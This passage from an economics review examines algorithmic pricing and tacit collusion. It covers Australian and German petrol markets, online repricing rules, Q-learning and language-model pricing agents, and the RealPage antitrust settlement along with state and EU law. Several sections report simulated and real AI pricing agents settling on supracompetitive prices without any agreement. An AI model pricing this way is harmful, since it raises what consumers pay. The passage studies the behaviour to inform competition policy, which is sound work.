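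Perth is the main exception, since its drivers had good information and used it. A few large retailers dominated the market, the rule fixed the time of every price change, and the retailers had years to experiment. Any of these could have mattered, and we can't tell which from a single city. Luco cites two studies of how markups on South Korean petrol varied with smartphone ownership after disclosure. One found a slight increase and the other a decrease.

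A rule that hid rivals' prices only from pricing software would differ from all of these schemes because shoppers would keep their price information. The Danish and Chilean results suggest that such a rule could lower prices, provided it stopped sellers from learning what their rivals charged. An Australian case shows what can go wrong if only one seller loses access to its rivals' prices.

### A price service for sellers only

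Informed Sources, an Australian data company, collected petrol prices and shared them with retailers but not with drivers. Each subscriber uploaded the prices of all its stations every 15 or 30 minutes and could see every other subscriber's prices. In August 2014, the Australian competition authority brought a case against the company and the five largest retailers, all of which were subscribers. It alleged that retailers used the service to propose price increases, watch how rivals responded, and quickly withdraw any increase that rivals did not follow.

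The parties settled in December 2015, and one of the five, Coles, left the service in April 2016. Informed Sources then sent people to record prices at Coles stations once a day, soon covering 98 of them. Coles had lost rapid access to its rivals' prices, but its four main rivals could still see one another's prices and those at most Coles stations. The settlement also opened the data to app developers, but the apps available to drivers barely changed. The main change was in the information one seller had about the others, much as when Keppo and colleagues hid prices from one of two language-model sellers.

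Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that competition decreased, although the authority had expected it to increase. In a 2023 draft, Byrne and colleagues estimate that margins in Melbourne rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and by 3.4 cents at its rivals, increases of roughly 50%.

Petrol prices in Melbourne move in cycles, jumping by about 15 per cent and then falling for weeks as stations undercut each other. Byrne and colleagues compared margins at the same stage of the cycle before and after Coles left, using station prices from May 2015 to the end of 2017 and allowing for changes in wholesale costs. Before Coles left, stations cut prices until their margin over the wholesale price was about zero. Afterwards, Coles stopped cutting at a margin of 5.5 cents and its rivals at 1.8 cents, and the peaks were about 3 cents higher for everyone.

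Byrne and colleagues had no unaffected city for comparison, because Coles left the service across the country. Prices in Sydney changed in a similar way, and they found no merger or other large shock that could explain the increase. However, Coles's prices moved away from its rivals' in March 2016, a month before its contract ended. They suggest that Coles may have lost the data early, but they had not seen the contract. Three of the economists had also worked on the court case, two for the authority and one for 7-Eleven.

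Retaliation is not needed to explain the result. A seller that can't watch its rivals changes its price less often, so its rivals can treat that price as fixed for a while. Byrne and colleagues show this with two sellers on a line, each with cost c per unit. Seller 2 sees seller 1's price p₁ and maximises its own profit by charging

p₂ = (p₁ + t + c) / 2.

Here t again measures how much customers mind travelling. Seller 2 raises p₂ by half a cent for each extra cent on p₁, so seller 1 loses fewer customers by raising its price than it would if p₂ stayed fixed. If t is 10 cents, two sellers that choose their prices at the same time both add 10 cents to their cost. If seller 1 commits to a price first, it adds 15 cents and seller 2 adds 12.5. Seller 1's share of customers falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent, but its profit, averaged over all customers in the market, rises from 5 to 5.6 cents. Seller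 2's profit, measured the same way, rises from 5 to 7.8 cents.

The Melbourne data follow this pattern closely. Coles stations went from an average of 1.7 price cuts in the first tenth of a cycle to 0.5, while rivals cut prices as often as before. In surveys of Melbourne drivers, the share who usually bought from Coles fell from 44 per cent in 2015 to 30 per cent in 2017, though each survey had fewer than 200 respondents. Byrne and colleagues estimate that Coles's daily profit rose by 4 per cent and its rivals' profits by 38 to 77 per cent.

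This seems to contradict Keppo and colleagues, who found lower prices when one seller was blind. The main difference is where prices started. In the logit market, the same first-mover calculation gives about 1.64 for the blind seller and 1.55 for the other, an average of 1.59. That is almost the average the DeepSeek sellers charged with one of them blind, and it is between the competitive price and what they charged when neither was blind. Blinding one seller may therefore lower prices that start near the monopoly level and raise those that start near the competitive level. Melbourne's retailers had been competing their margins away for part of every cycle, so their prices had more room to rise.

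The Melbourne case is only roughly comparable to hiding rivals' prices from one pricing program, because Coles could still see some prices. It saw fewer of them, and saw them later, but its staff could read the signs at nearby stations, and drivers' apps showed some prices, often days late.

Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024), in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, ask what would have worked better. They model the price jump at the start of each cycle. Every retailer wants prices to rise, but the first to raise them loses customers until the others follow. When all retailers can see each other's prices, the first increase quickly sets off the rest. If only one retailer cannot see the others' prices, it can go first, knowing that the others will see its increase and follow. The jumps in Melbourne did continue after Coles left.

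If two large retailers can't see each other's prices, neither can raise its price first and count on the other to notice quickly. Byrne and colleagues predict that prices then stay low, but only if the first to raise its price loses enough sales. It loses more when drivers respond strongly to price differences, so keeping drivers informed and hiding prices from rival retailers could reinforce each other. Nobody has tried hiding both retailers' prices from each other in Melbourne, so the prediction remains untested.

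### When sellers copy the most profitable rival

All of these explanations assume that sellers think about how their rivals will react, but some people simply copy whoever earned the most. *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1999) tested this in laboratory markets where groups of four people chose how much to produce. Markets were more competitive when participants were shown their rivals' outputs and profits, and less competitive when they were told more about demand and costs. Some participants copied successful rivals when they had the information to do so, and markets with more copying were more competitive.

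The quantity-setting market of Calvano and colleagues shows why. With average demand, two sellers that each produce 75 units earn 11,250 each. If one expands to 85, it earns 11,900 and the other earns 10,500. A seller that copies the higher earner also moves to 85, and both then earn 11,050, less than at the start. While the price is above cost, the larger producer earns more, so each further experiment with a higher output prompts another round of copying. Output can rise past the competitive level of 100 each, and the process may stop only when the price no longer exceeds cost.

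Copying can also take prices below the competitive level when sellers choose prices. In the logit market, the ratio of two sellers' profits equals the ratio of (p − 1)e^(−4p) at their prices. That expression is largest at p = 1.25, so if two sellers charge different prices of at least 1.25, the one with the lower price always earns more. Sellers that tried small price cuts and copied whichever seller earned more would move from the monopoly price of 1.92, past the competitive price of 1.47, to 1.25.

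Sellers that retaliate and sellers that copy the highest earner both answer a price cut with a cut of their own. Sellers that retaliate later go back to the high price, but a seller that copies the highest earner has no reason to follow a price increase, since whoever raised its price first is earning less than the others. More information about rivals is therefore most likely to lower prices when sellers can see each other's profits, have similar costs, and judge a price by last round's earnings without considering how rivals will respond. Melbourne's petrol retailers shared prices but not profits, and they regularly followed a leader's increase even though undercutting it would have won them more customers that day.

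## Real pricing software and how far it resembles the simulations

Markets where software sets prices are harder to study than the disclosure cases, because firms rarely reveal what software they use or how it works. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), a study of batteries that sell electricity in Australia, still describes direct evidence on algorithms and collusion as scarce. The best-known evidence comes from German petrol stations, where margins rose after many stations appear to have bought pricing software. It is less clear whether this software behaved like the simulated agents, because fixed rules that react to a rival's current price can also raise prices. Some economists doubt that the Q-learning results apply to any real firm.

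### Finding the German stations that adopted software

According to trade publications, pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. No public record shows which stations bought the software. But Germany's price transparency unit collects every price change at every station, so the economists could look for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly.

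Clark and Ershov (2023), two of Assad's co-authors, summarise the method. Assad and colleagues tracked how many times a day each station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. For each of the four markers, a statistical test compared the station's behaviour before and after every possible week and picked the week with the sharpest break. Assad and colleagues classed a station as an adopter if at least two of its four break weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this condition.

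Many such matches could be coincidences. If a station's four break weeks fell at random over three years, at least two of them would be within four weeks of each other about a quarter of the time. The timing of the breaks is better evidence of adoption, because most came in the summer of 2017, just as the software reached the market. Still, the stations classified as adopters probably include some that didn't buy the software and leave out some that did.

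An ambitious manager might buy pricing software and also raise margins for other reasons, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. Assad and colleagues instead used differences between brands in head-office support. A head office can subsidise the software or help stations install it, which makes adoption more likely at all the brand's stations, whoever manages them. The economists could not observe this support, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy.

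An invented example shows how the estimate works. Suppose 10 per cent of one brand's stations adopt and 60 per cent of another's do, and margins rise by half a cent a litre more at the second brand. If the extra 50 percentage points of adoption caused the extra half cent, adoption raises an adopting station's margin by 1 cent a litre (0.5/0.5).

This assumes that head offices affected margins only through the software. If a head office paid for software and also told its stations to compete less, the estimate would overstate the software's effect. Mislabelled stations can also inflate the estimate. If the true difference in adoption between the two brands were 70 percentage points, the same half cent would imply an effect of only 0.7 cents.

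### Higher margins where every station adopted

Clark and Ershov report that adopting pricing software raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average. The published study finds an increase only at stations with local competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did.

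Figures for this last increase vary. An early version of the study by Assad and the same co-authors gave 28 per cent for markets with two stations, which Bichler and colleagues quote. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30 per cent for markets with two or three stations in its notice for a talk by Ershov in July 2024. The size of the increase is therefore less certain than the pattern, which stayed the same from version to version.

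In a draft that used three markers of adoption instead of four, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 1.60 euros on a 50-litre tank, when both stations in a duopoly adopted pricing software. Margins did not change when only one station adopted it. At stations with no rival in their postcode, average margins did not change significantly, and the highest prices fell.

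The stations without rivals help to rule out some explanations. If the software raised margins by predicting demand better, or if a brand's head office had ordered higher prices everywhere, margins should have risen at these stations too. The increase therefore seems to come from weaker competition between stations, although competition can weaken for reasons other than collusion.

In the same draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to respond to a price increase. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the software gradually learned that undercutting would not be profitable.

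A year is far too short for the kind of learning in the simulations. Even a station that changes its price 20 times a day makes only 7,300 changes a year, less than 2 per cent of the 400,000 rounds that the fastest-learning agents in Calvano and colleagues' simulations needed. The petrol software had a head start, because it trains on past prices, costs and sales before it sets any prices. But people could also have caused the delay, for example if the developers adjusted the software or managers took time to trust it. Developers told customers that most adopters let the software run without human intervention, which makes it less likely that managers' distrust caused the delay.

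### What the German study leaves open

Assad and colleagues did not observe which software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that one supplier's product, from a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If rival stations bought from the same supplier, that supplier could have used data from all of them to coordinate their prices, or its program might have behaved alike at each station. Neither would require two independent programs to learn to collude. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol pricing software so that researchers can tell these cases apart.

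Researchers have compiled a list by hand that matches each large Australian battery to the company whose software bids for it. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* argues that a shared supplier makes sellers respond to common information in correlated ways. This resembles the concern about sellers whose price experiments coincide, except that here the sellers share a supplier as well as a method.

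The German study also can't show how much the software depended on seeing rivals' prices. Every station's prices were public before and after adoption, so there were no adopters without access to rivals' prices to serve as a comparison.

Swedish petrol stations are a useful comparison because *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) has data on which algorithm each station used and when. Only a few used AI between 2021 and 2023. These stations changed their prices much more often after adopting it, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Fixed rules were far more common, and three of the four major chains bought theirs from outside suppliers.

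A handful of stations is too few to contradict the German result, especially since margins in Germany rose only where all local rivals had adopted algorithms. But in Swedish markets with two stations, algorithms also reacted to price cuts faster than people did, and nearly all Swedish algorithms were fixed rules. Quick responses to price cuts in Germany are therefore weak evidence that the software there had learned anything.

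### How a fixed rule can raise prices

A seller can raise the market price just by using software that follows a slower rival. In the market of Hansen and colleagues, where a seller that charges p against a rival's r sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r units at no cost, the competitive price is 0.4 and the monopoly price 0.8. Suppose seller 1 changes its price once a week, while seller 2's software checks that price every few minutes and always charges 5 per cent less. Then r = 0.95p, and seller 1 sells

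0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6 × 0.95p = 0.48 − 0.33p.

Seller 1's best price is 0.48/(2 × 0.33) = 0.73, and seller 2 charges 0.69. Seller 2's rule of always undercutting has raised both prices by more than 70 per cent. Seller 1 gains little by cutting its price, because seller 2's software cuts its own price within minutes and seller 1 loses most of the extra customers.

The table compares this rule with three others. In each row, seller 1 knows the rule and chooses its most profitable price.

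| Seller 2's software | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not react, charges 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Charges its most profitable reply | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.146 | 0.158 |
| Charges 5 per cent less | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.175 | 0.204 |
| Matches seller 1 exactly | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

The last two rules depend on seller 2 not overriding its software. If seller 1's price is 0.73, seller 2 could earn 0.233 until seller 1's next update by cutting its own price to 0.51. The second rule doesn't have this problem, because the software already makes the most profitable reply. Prices under that rule are still above the competitive level, for the same reason that Coles's rivals in Melbourne gained when Coles could no longer react quickly to them.

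Brown and MacKay analyse a general version of this problem, in which sellers differ in how often they change prices and can use rules that depend on their rivals' prices. They look for equilibria where sellers respond only to current conditions, which excludes punishment for past behaviour. Simple rules can still raise prices in these equilibria, widen the price differences between sellers, and make mergers more harmful to customers. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law article that MacKay co-wrote, treats this as a separate harm from collusion.

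Their data on five online retailers fit the model. The retailer that updated its prices daily charged 10 per cent more for the same products than the fastest one, and those that updated weekly charged about 30 per cent more. The faster seller is also cheaper in the second and third rows of the table. The software may not have caused these price differences, since slower retailers may have more loyal customers or offer better delivery. The differences also don't show what the fastest retailer would have charged without its software.

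Such a rule needs only the rival's latest price, so erasing the price history would not affect it. Hiding the current price as well would stop the software from following it, and in this example both sellers would have reason to return to 0.40. The high prices therefore depend on the software seeing the rival's price, even though neither seller punishes the other.

The example does not fit the German petrol stations especially well. In the table, one piece of fast software is enough to raise prices, but German margins stayed the same when only one of two stations adopted pricing software. A better fit is a pair of rules that make both stations match price cuts within minutes. Where petrol prices move in cycles, as in Melbourne, neither station would then gain many customers by cutting first, so prices would fall more slowly after each jump and average margins would rise. Programmers could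 write such rules without having the software learn anything.

### Repricing rules on online marketplaces

Small online sellers can rent software that changes their prices automatically. Bichler and colleagues cite a count of more than 130 companies offering 185 pricing algorithms in 2021. A typical rule might be to charge one cent less than the cheapest rival but never less than 10 euros. Two sellers with this rule would quickly drive each other's prices down to 10 euros.

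Such software seems to lower prices at first. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff finds that sellers cut their prices by about 17 per cent when they started using a repricing tool, and that market prices fell by nearly 10 per cent.

Software companies responded with "resetting" rules, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that rivals will follow. If one of the two sellers returns to 20 euros every night, the other's software responds by raising its price to 19.99. The two then undercut each other again until the next reset. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent after a seller adopted such a rule. If that increase followed the earlier fall of nearly 10 per cent in the same market, the price would end up almost exactly where it started.

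Klein's turn-taking Q-learning agents found a similar cycle by trial and error. On the real marketplace, software companies designed the price increases to escape competition, and rivals' simpler rules followed them. Musolff's model suggests that the average price over such a cycle will be the monopoly price, and that prices could rise much further if more sellers used these rules. But cycles were rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

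Resetting works only if the rival's software can see the higher price. Otherwise the rival's software would stay at 10 euros, and the seller that reset its price would lose customers every night without getting the rival to raise its own. But the initial price cuts also depend on seeing rivals' prices, because software can't undercut a price it can't see. The effect of hiding prices in these markets would therefore depend on how many sellers use resetting rules and how many only undercut.

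Real online sellers also make decisions that most simulations leave out. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers that use learning algorithms to choose prices and advertising together. Its Amazon data are consistent with lower prices where searching takes customers a lot of effort and sellers use algorithms more.

### Learning time and shared settings

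Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning takes too long to matter to a firm, and a short calculation supports this objection. At the usual discount factor of 0.95, the first 100 rounds account for more than 99 per cent of the value of all future profits, but the agents need at least 400,000 rounds to settle. An owner who discounted profits at the same rate would place almost no value on those earned after the agents had settled.

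The objection is weaker if rounds are very short. At one round a second, 400,000 rounds would take less than five days, and an owner would hardly discount profits over that time. But few shops get useful sales data every second. Amazon prices reportedly changed about every ten minutes on average in 2018, and at that pace the same training would take more than seven years.

Den Boer and his co-authors also doubt that competing firms would independently choose the same algorithm, start time, settings and list of possible prices, since Q-learning earned less than the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried. Firms that coordinated all these choices might already have a cartel agreement, which competition law covers. The researchers think authorities have little reason so far to be suspicious of pricing algorithms, except those that implement a cartel or have collusion written into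 their code.

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when competing owners choose their pricing agents' settings. Each owner picked a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor, with ten possible values for each. The agents competed for 40,000 rounds in a winner-takes-all market, and each could see its rival's last price. The researchers ran each of the million combinations of the two owners' choices 40 times and counted the profits from every round, including those lost while the agents were still learning.

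There was only one pair of settings from which neither owner could gain by changing its own. In that pair, both owners chose the same settings, and prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. Much higher prices were possible, but only if the owners chose their settings jointly. In the best joint outcomes, the two agents always had different settings, so the higher prices depended on the owners coordinating rather than on their agents being identical.

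These owners came much closer to competition than those in Conjeaud's model, who used stateless agents and did not bear the losses from mistakes made during learning. Leaving out those losses is more realistic for a firm that trains its software beforehand than for one that trains it in the market.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated the problem of slow learning. They point out that better algorithms could learn faster, and suggest that firms could train their agents offline, in a simulated market, so that the agents "start to collude the moment they engage in real action". The firms would then lose no money during training.

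Bichler and colleagues observe that there is no evidence that real sellers widely use Q-learning. Its slowness and its success in simulations are therefore weak evidence about the software that sellers do use. The same researchers found that simulated sellers using different learning algorithms soon reached competitive prices. That is somewhat reassuring, because more than a hundred companies sell pricing software, but less so for local markets where most sellers rent their software from the same one or two suppliers.

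### Opponents that never trained together

A seller's agent trained offline would normally train against a copy of itself or a guess about its rival, then meet an agent that had trained elsewhere. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested this by matching Q-learning agents that had the same settings but had trained with different partners. According to Carissimo and colleagues' summary, collusion broke down and prices became competitive.

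The forced price-cut tests suggest why. Suppose one pair of agents has settled at 1.78 and another at 1.82, and one agent from each pair meets the other. Each now faces a pair of prices that it rarely saw late in its training, so the corresponding row of its table may contain poor estimates. Unexpected price rises can set off price wars too, so either agent might start one in response to the other's normal price. The agents could then fail to return to a high price, because each learned to end price wars with its original partner, whose responses had developed alongside its own.

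This shows that high prices in training do not guarantee high prices in the market, but agents that kept learning after they met might get back to high prices. An agent could also train against many different partners, or on records of its actual rivals' past behaviour. The software that German petrol stations bought resembles an agent trained on such records, because it starts with historical data that include competitors' prices and then updates continuously. If it learned to collude, it did so with real rivals rather than with a copy of itself in a simulation.

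Den Boer and his co-authors have a more basic doubt about what the agents learned. In *Artificial Collusion*, they simplify the market to two prices and show that non-collusive strategies can produce the same fall and recovery after a forced price cut. This doesn't refute Calvano and colleagues' calculation that most of the cuts they tried lost money, but it is a reason not to infer collusion from price patterns alone, which are usually all that outsiders can observe in a real market.

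### Language models and the missing field evidence

The objection about learning time mostly doesn't apply to language models, as the GPT-4 sellers showed. The objection about shared settings is also weaker for them, because two shops can end up with the same model by subscribing to the same popular service. Each shop would still write its own instructions, and the wording made a large difference to prices.

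Pricing agents can still struggle to keep prices high against unfamiliar opponents. Keppo and colleagues found that high prices broke down when they paired language-model sellers with Q-learning sellers, and Lee's mixture of four language models earned little more than competitive profits. But Lee's mixed Gemini and Claude sellers earned high profits, so language models with no history of playing each other can sometimes settle on a common high price. Q-learning agents from separate training runs seem to have difficulty doing this.

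Evidence from actual businesses lags well behind these simulations. The German study covers software that stations adopted around 2017, and the Swedish and online retail studies mostly cover fixed pricing rules. None of them measures prices set by a language model, so they cannot show whether those prices are high or what information about rivals the model receives.

That information could be very different from what Fish and colleagues gave their sellers, which was an accurate table covering one rival and one product. A real shop might connect its model to a commercial price feed, give it only the shop's own sales data, or let it search rivals' websites. A model that searched for itself could miss discounts or confuse similar products, and it would see each rival's price only when it searched. It could also find prices that nobody had given it, so removing rivals' prices from the shop's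 data feed would not be enough to hide them.

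## Legal limits on the competitor data that pricing software may use

In the United States and the European Union, a seller may generally look up a rival's posted prices and respond to them, by hand or with software. Rivals have much less freedom to share private information. The best-known case on pricing software, against the American company RealPage, concerned private rental data. Its settlement does not restrict the use of public prices, which were all that most of the simulated agents needed to reach supracompetitive prices.

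### Why the law acts on agreements and private data

The main US law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It therefore requires an agreement between at least two parties, and two agents that separately learn to respond to price cuts have not made one. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of cooperation. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 1975, in the *Suiker Unie* sugar case, that firms may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do or are likely to do, as long as they have no contact with those rivals that influences or reveals future conduct.

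In 1962, the American lawyer Donald Turner gave a practical reason for such a limit. A seller with few rivals can't sensibly ignore how they will react. A court that banned tacit collusion would have to either order the seller to behave irrationally or set the seller's prices itself.

Competitors must contact each other to share private data, and a court can prohibit that contact. In *Container Corporation* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers that had told each other, on request, their latest prices to particular customers, even though they had not agreed on what to charge. US courts usually judge such exchanges by their likely effect on competition.

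Until 2023, official US guidance treated a third-party survey as normally safe if the data were more than three months old and each figure combined at least five firms. The guidance was written for health care but widely used in other industries. The Danish concrete prices were about three months old, and publishing them still seems to have ended secret discounts, though the Danish authority published each plant's prices separately.

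### The private data in RealPage's software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the amended complaint, reprinted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), RealPage estimates its own share of the market for such software at 80 per cent or more.

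Landlords that used RealPage's two main products agreed to share data on every lease, and RealPage updated this data nightly. It included the rent after discounts, the length of the lease and whether it was still in force. Landlords also shared how many people had visited a building or applied to live there. RealPage collected more information through thousands of phone calls a month.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two stages in which the software used these data. In training, RealPage used pooled data to build models that predict how likely a prospective tenant is to apply and how likely a current tenant is to renew. At runtime, the software used these models and competitors' data again to recommend a rent for a particular building. It also calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' rents. According to the complaint, recommendations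 could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. RealPage told one landlord that competitors' data could show when to raise a rent by $50 that day instead of $10.

Private data can reveal discounts that advertised prices leave out. Suppose a building advertises an apartment at $2,000 a month but privately offers a free month on a one-year lease, so the tenant pays an average of $1,833 a month. A rival that sees only the advertisement would miss this 8 per cent discount, but the nightly data would include it. Stigler thought secret discounts like this made cartels hard to enforce.

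The department alleged that landlords unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their prices, and that RealPage monopolised the market for the software. These claims did not depend on retaliation against such discounts.

No trial has established how much the software raised rents. A separate settlement with renters uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. A lawyer for RealPage told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Ye cites a study by Calder-Wang and Kim that found rental software made landlords cut rents faster in downturns and raise them faster in recoveries. Better forecasts of demand could produce that pattern without collusion.

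### What the settlement allows

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different limits for each use of other landlords' private data.

| Use of other landlords' private data | Limit |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Prohibited, with two narrow exceptions |
| Training models | Only data at least 12 months old and not from a lease still in force |
| Using rents in training | Only for the model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer |
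| Using location in training | No finer than a state for three existing models, and no finer than the whole country for others |
| Showing the data to landlords | Generally prohibited, even if old, anonymous or averaged |

The age limit is based on the usual length of a lease. Most leases last 12 months and only about 7 per cent last longer, so once a copy of the database is at least 16 months old, the settlement treats the leases in it as no longer in force.

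One exception applies to buildings that have less than two years of data and whose owners have no comparable building. RealPage may supplement these buildings' data with another owner's, but only from a different metropolitan area. The other exception covers surveys from before the end of September 2024, but RealPage may not conduct new surveys of private data for its pricing software.

The software may still use anything readily accessible to the public, including advertised rents, discounts and vacancies. The definition of public data also covers what a landlord tells anyone who reasonably presents as a prospective renter. The software may therefore use a discount that a leasing office offers to every caller, but not one negotiated privately with a single tenant.

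The judgment also covers the software's design. If RealPage lets recommendations exceed the price ceiling by 5 per cent, it must let them fall 5 per cent below the floor. It may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make it harder to reject them. A monitor will check compliance for at least three years, and the department may inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

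In May 2026, a federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The department had considered eight public comments and left the terms unchanged (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2026). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing.

A court refused to dismiss several states' claims against RealPage, as Perlman reported in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (2026). In October 2026, a court in Tennessee approved the renters' settlement, under which 41 landlords and property managers will pay $359.9 million while denying wrongdoing. IBTimes UK reports that the renters' claims against RealPage itself continue.

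The department has also settled with landlords. In July 2026 it proposed terms for the property manager Willow Bridge in another *Proposed Final Judgment* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). Willow Bridge may not train its own software on other companies' private data of any age, but it may use a RealPage product that follows the looser 12-month rule. Under the proposed terms, data do not become private merely because a company sells them by subscription, so a landlord could pay for a fast feed of advertised rents.

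### A shared vendor does not need sellers to watch each other

In the simulations, each seller's agent had to learn about its rival from prices or profits. A vendor that advises both sellers can coordinate their prices directly. In Hansen and colleagues' market, the competitive price is 0.4 and the monopoly price is 0.8. If one vendor recommends 0.8 to both sellers and they accept, each earns 0.192 a round instead of 0.144. Neither seller has to see the other's price, and the vendor needs only a good estimate of demand.

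Sellers still have an incentive to undercut each other. If one charges 0.8, the other can earn 0.256 by dropping its price to 0.53, so the vendor has to get both to follow its advice. The settlement's ban on rewards for accepting recommendations is therefore as relevant as its limits on data. The complaint alleges that RealPage monitored whether landlords followed its recommendations and tried to end discounts such as free months of rent.

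Critics doubt that the settlement does enough about this. Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, as saying "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The American Antitrust Institute, in *AAI Files Comments with DOJ on Proposed RealPage Settlement*, also questions whether the terms would stop RealPage from managing a cartel by algorithm. If public data are good enough to estimate demand, a vendor could still recommend high rents to every landlord without private data. It would then matter more whether landlords decide independently.

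### State laws and European guidance

California's law applies to all industries and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers a "common pricing algorithm", which the California Legislature defines as a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices or other terms. The definition doesn't distinguish public from private data. An earlier text for the same section of the code, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have banned any pricing algorithm that used or was trained on competitors' nonpublic data.

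The enacted law covers more kinds of data but less conduct. It prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. Firms' own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected", according to a legislative analysis that Paul, Weiss quote in *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. The law would therefore not apply to a shop with its own learning agent, even if the agent checked every rival's website each minute.

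California also made it easier to start a lawsuit. According to the California Energy Commission (2026), a complaint must plausibly allege an agreement but need not include facts that tend to rule out the defendants having acted independently. A complaint can therefore proceed even if parallel prices also have an innocent explanation, though the plaintiff must still prove an agreement later. Alston & Bird (2025) report that a companion law raised the maximum criminal penalty for companies to $6 million.

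New York's law covers only residential rents, but one provision went further by prohibiting landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". On 29 September 2026, a federal court blocked the state's attorney general from enforcing that provision (Lowenstein Sandler, *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law*, 2026). The court read the provision as prohibiting landlords from following the advice of a consultant who had used software to analyse public rents, and objected that the law ignored the difference between public and private data.

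The judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution partly protects, but called the decision a "close call", according to *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, 2026). The ruling is preliminary, and a separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains in force. The attorney general asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request in late October (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026).

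The European Commission's 2023 *Guidelines on horizontal co-operation agreements* explain how Article 101 applies to exchanges of information, including exchanges through a shared algorithm. Exchanging genuinely public information is unlikely to break the law, but information is genuinely public only if customers and competitors can all get it equally easily and cheaply. The 2011 version gives the example of four petrol companies that phone each other with their current prices. Every station displays its prices, but the Commission did not consider the information genuinely public, because anyone else would have to spend time and money driving around to collect it.

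Under this test, a price service for sellers only, like Informed Sources in Australia, could face stricter treatment than under the Willow Bridge terms. The guidelines also set no fixed age at which data become harmless. They suggest that information may count as historic once its age is several times the length of the industry's usual pricing cycle or contract. For one-year leases, that would mean several years instead of RealPage's 12 months. But a seller that collects rivals' posted prices by itself has not exchanged anything with them.

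| Rule | Does it reach public prices that software collects automatically? |
|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | No |
| California's law | Only if firms share the software and there is an anticompetitive agreement or coercion |
| New York's blocked provision | Yes, on the court's reading, if a landlord follows recommendations from coordinating software |
| European guidelines | Generally not, if each seller collects the prices independently |

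### How little this changes for the simulated agents

Most of the simulated sellers would be acting lawfully under all four rules, because each ran its own agent and learned from posted prices or its own profits. The closest simulation of a ban on private data is Calvano and colleagues' quantity-setting market. Hiding rivals' outputs there, while leaving the market price visible, lowered profits only modestly.

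Keppo and colleagues argue that their language-model results support the theory behind the RealPage case. In their experiment, prices fell when one seller could not see a rival's past prices. The settlement instead takes private data away from many landlords at once and lets all of them keep watching advertised rents, so the experiment is better evidence about hiding posted prices than about the settlement.

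The settlement's refusal to exempt averaged data is consistent with the simulation by Conjeaud and colleagues, even though they recommend publishing averages. In the simulation, prices were lower when averages replaced current prices, because the agents lost information. Landlords, by contrast, already see advertised rents, so averages of private rents would give them additional information.

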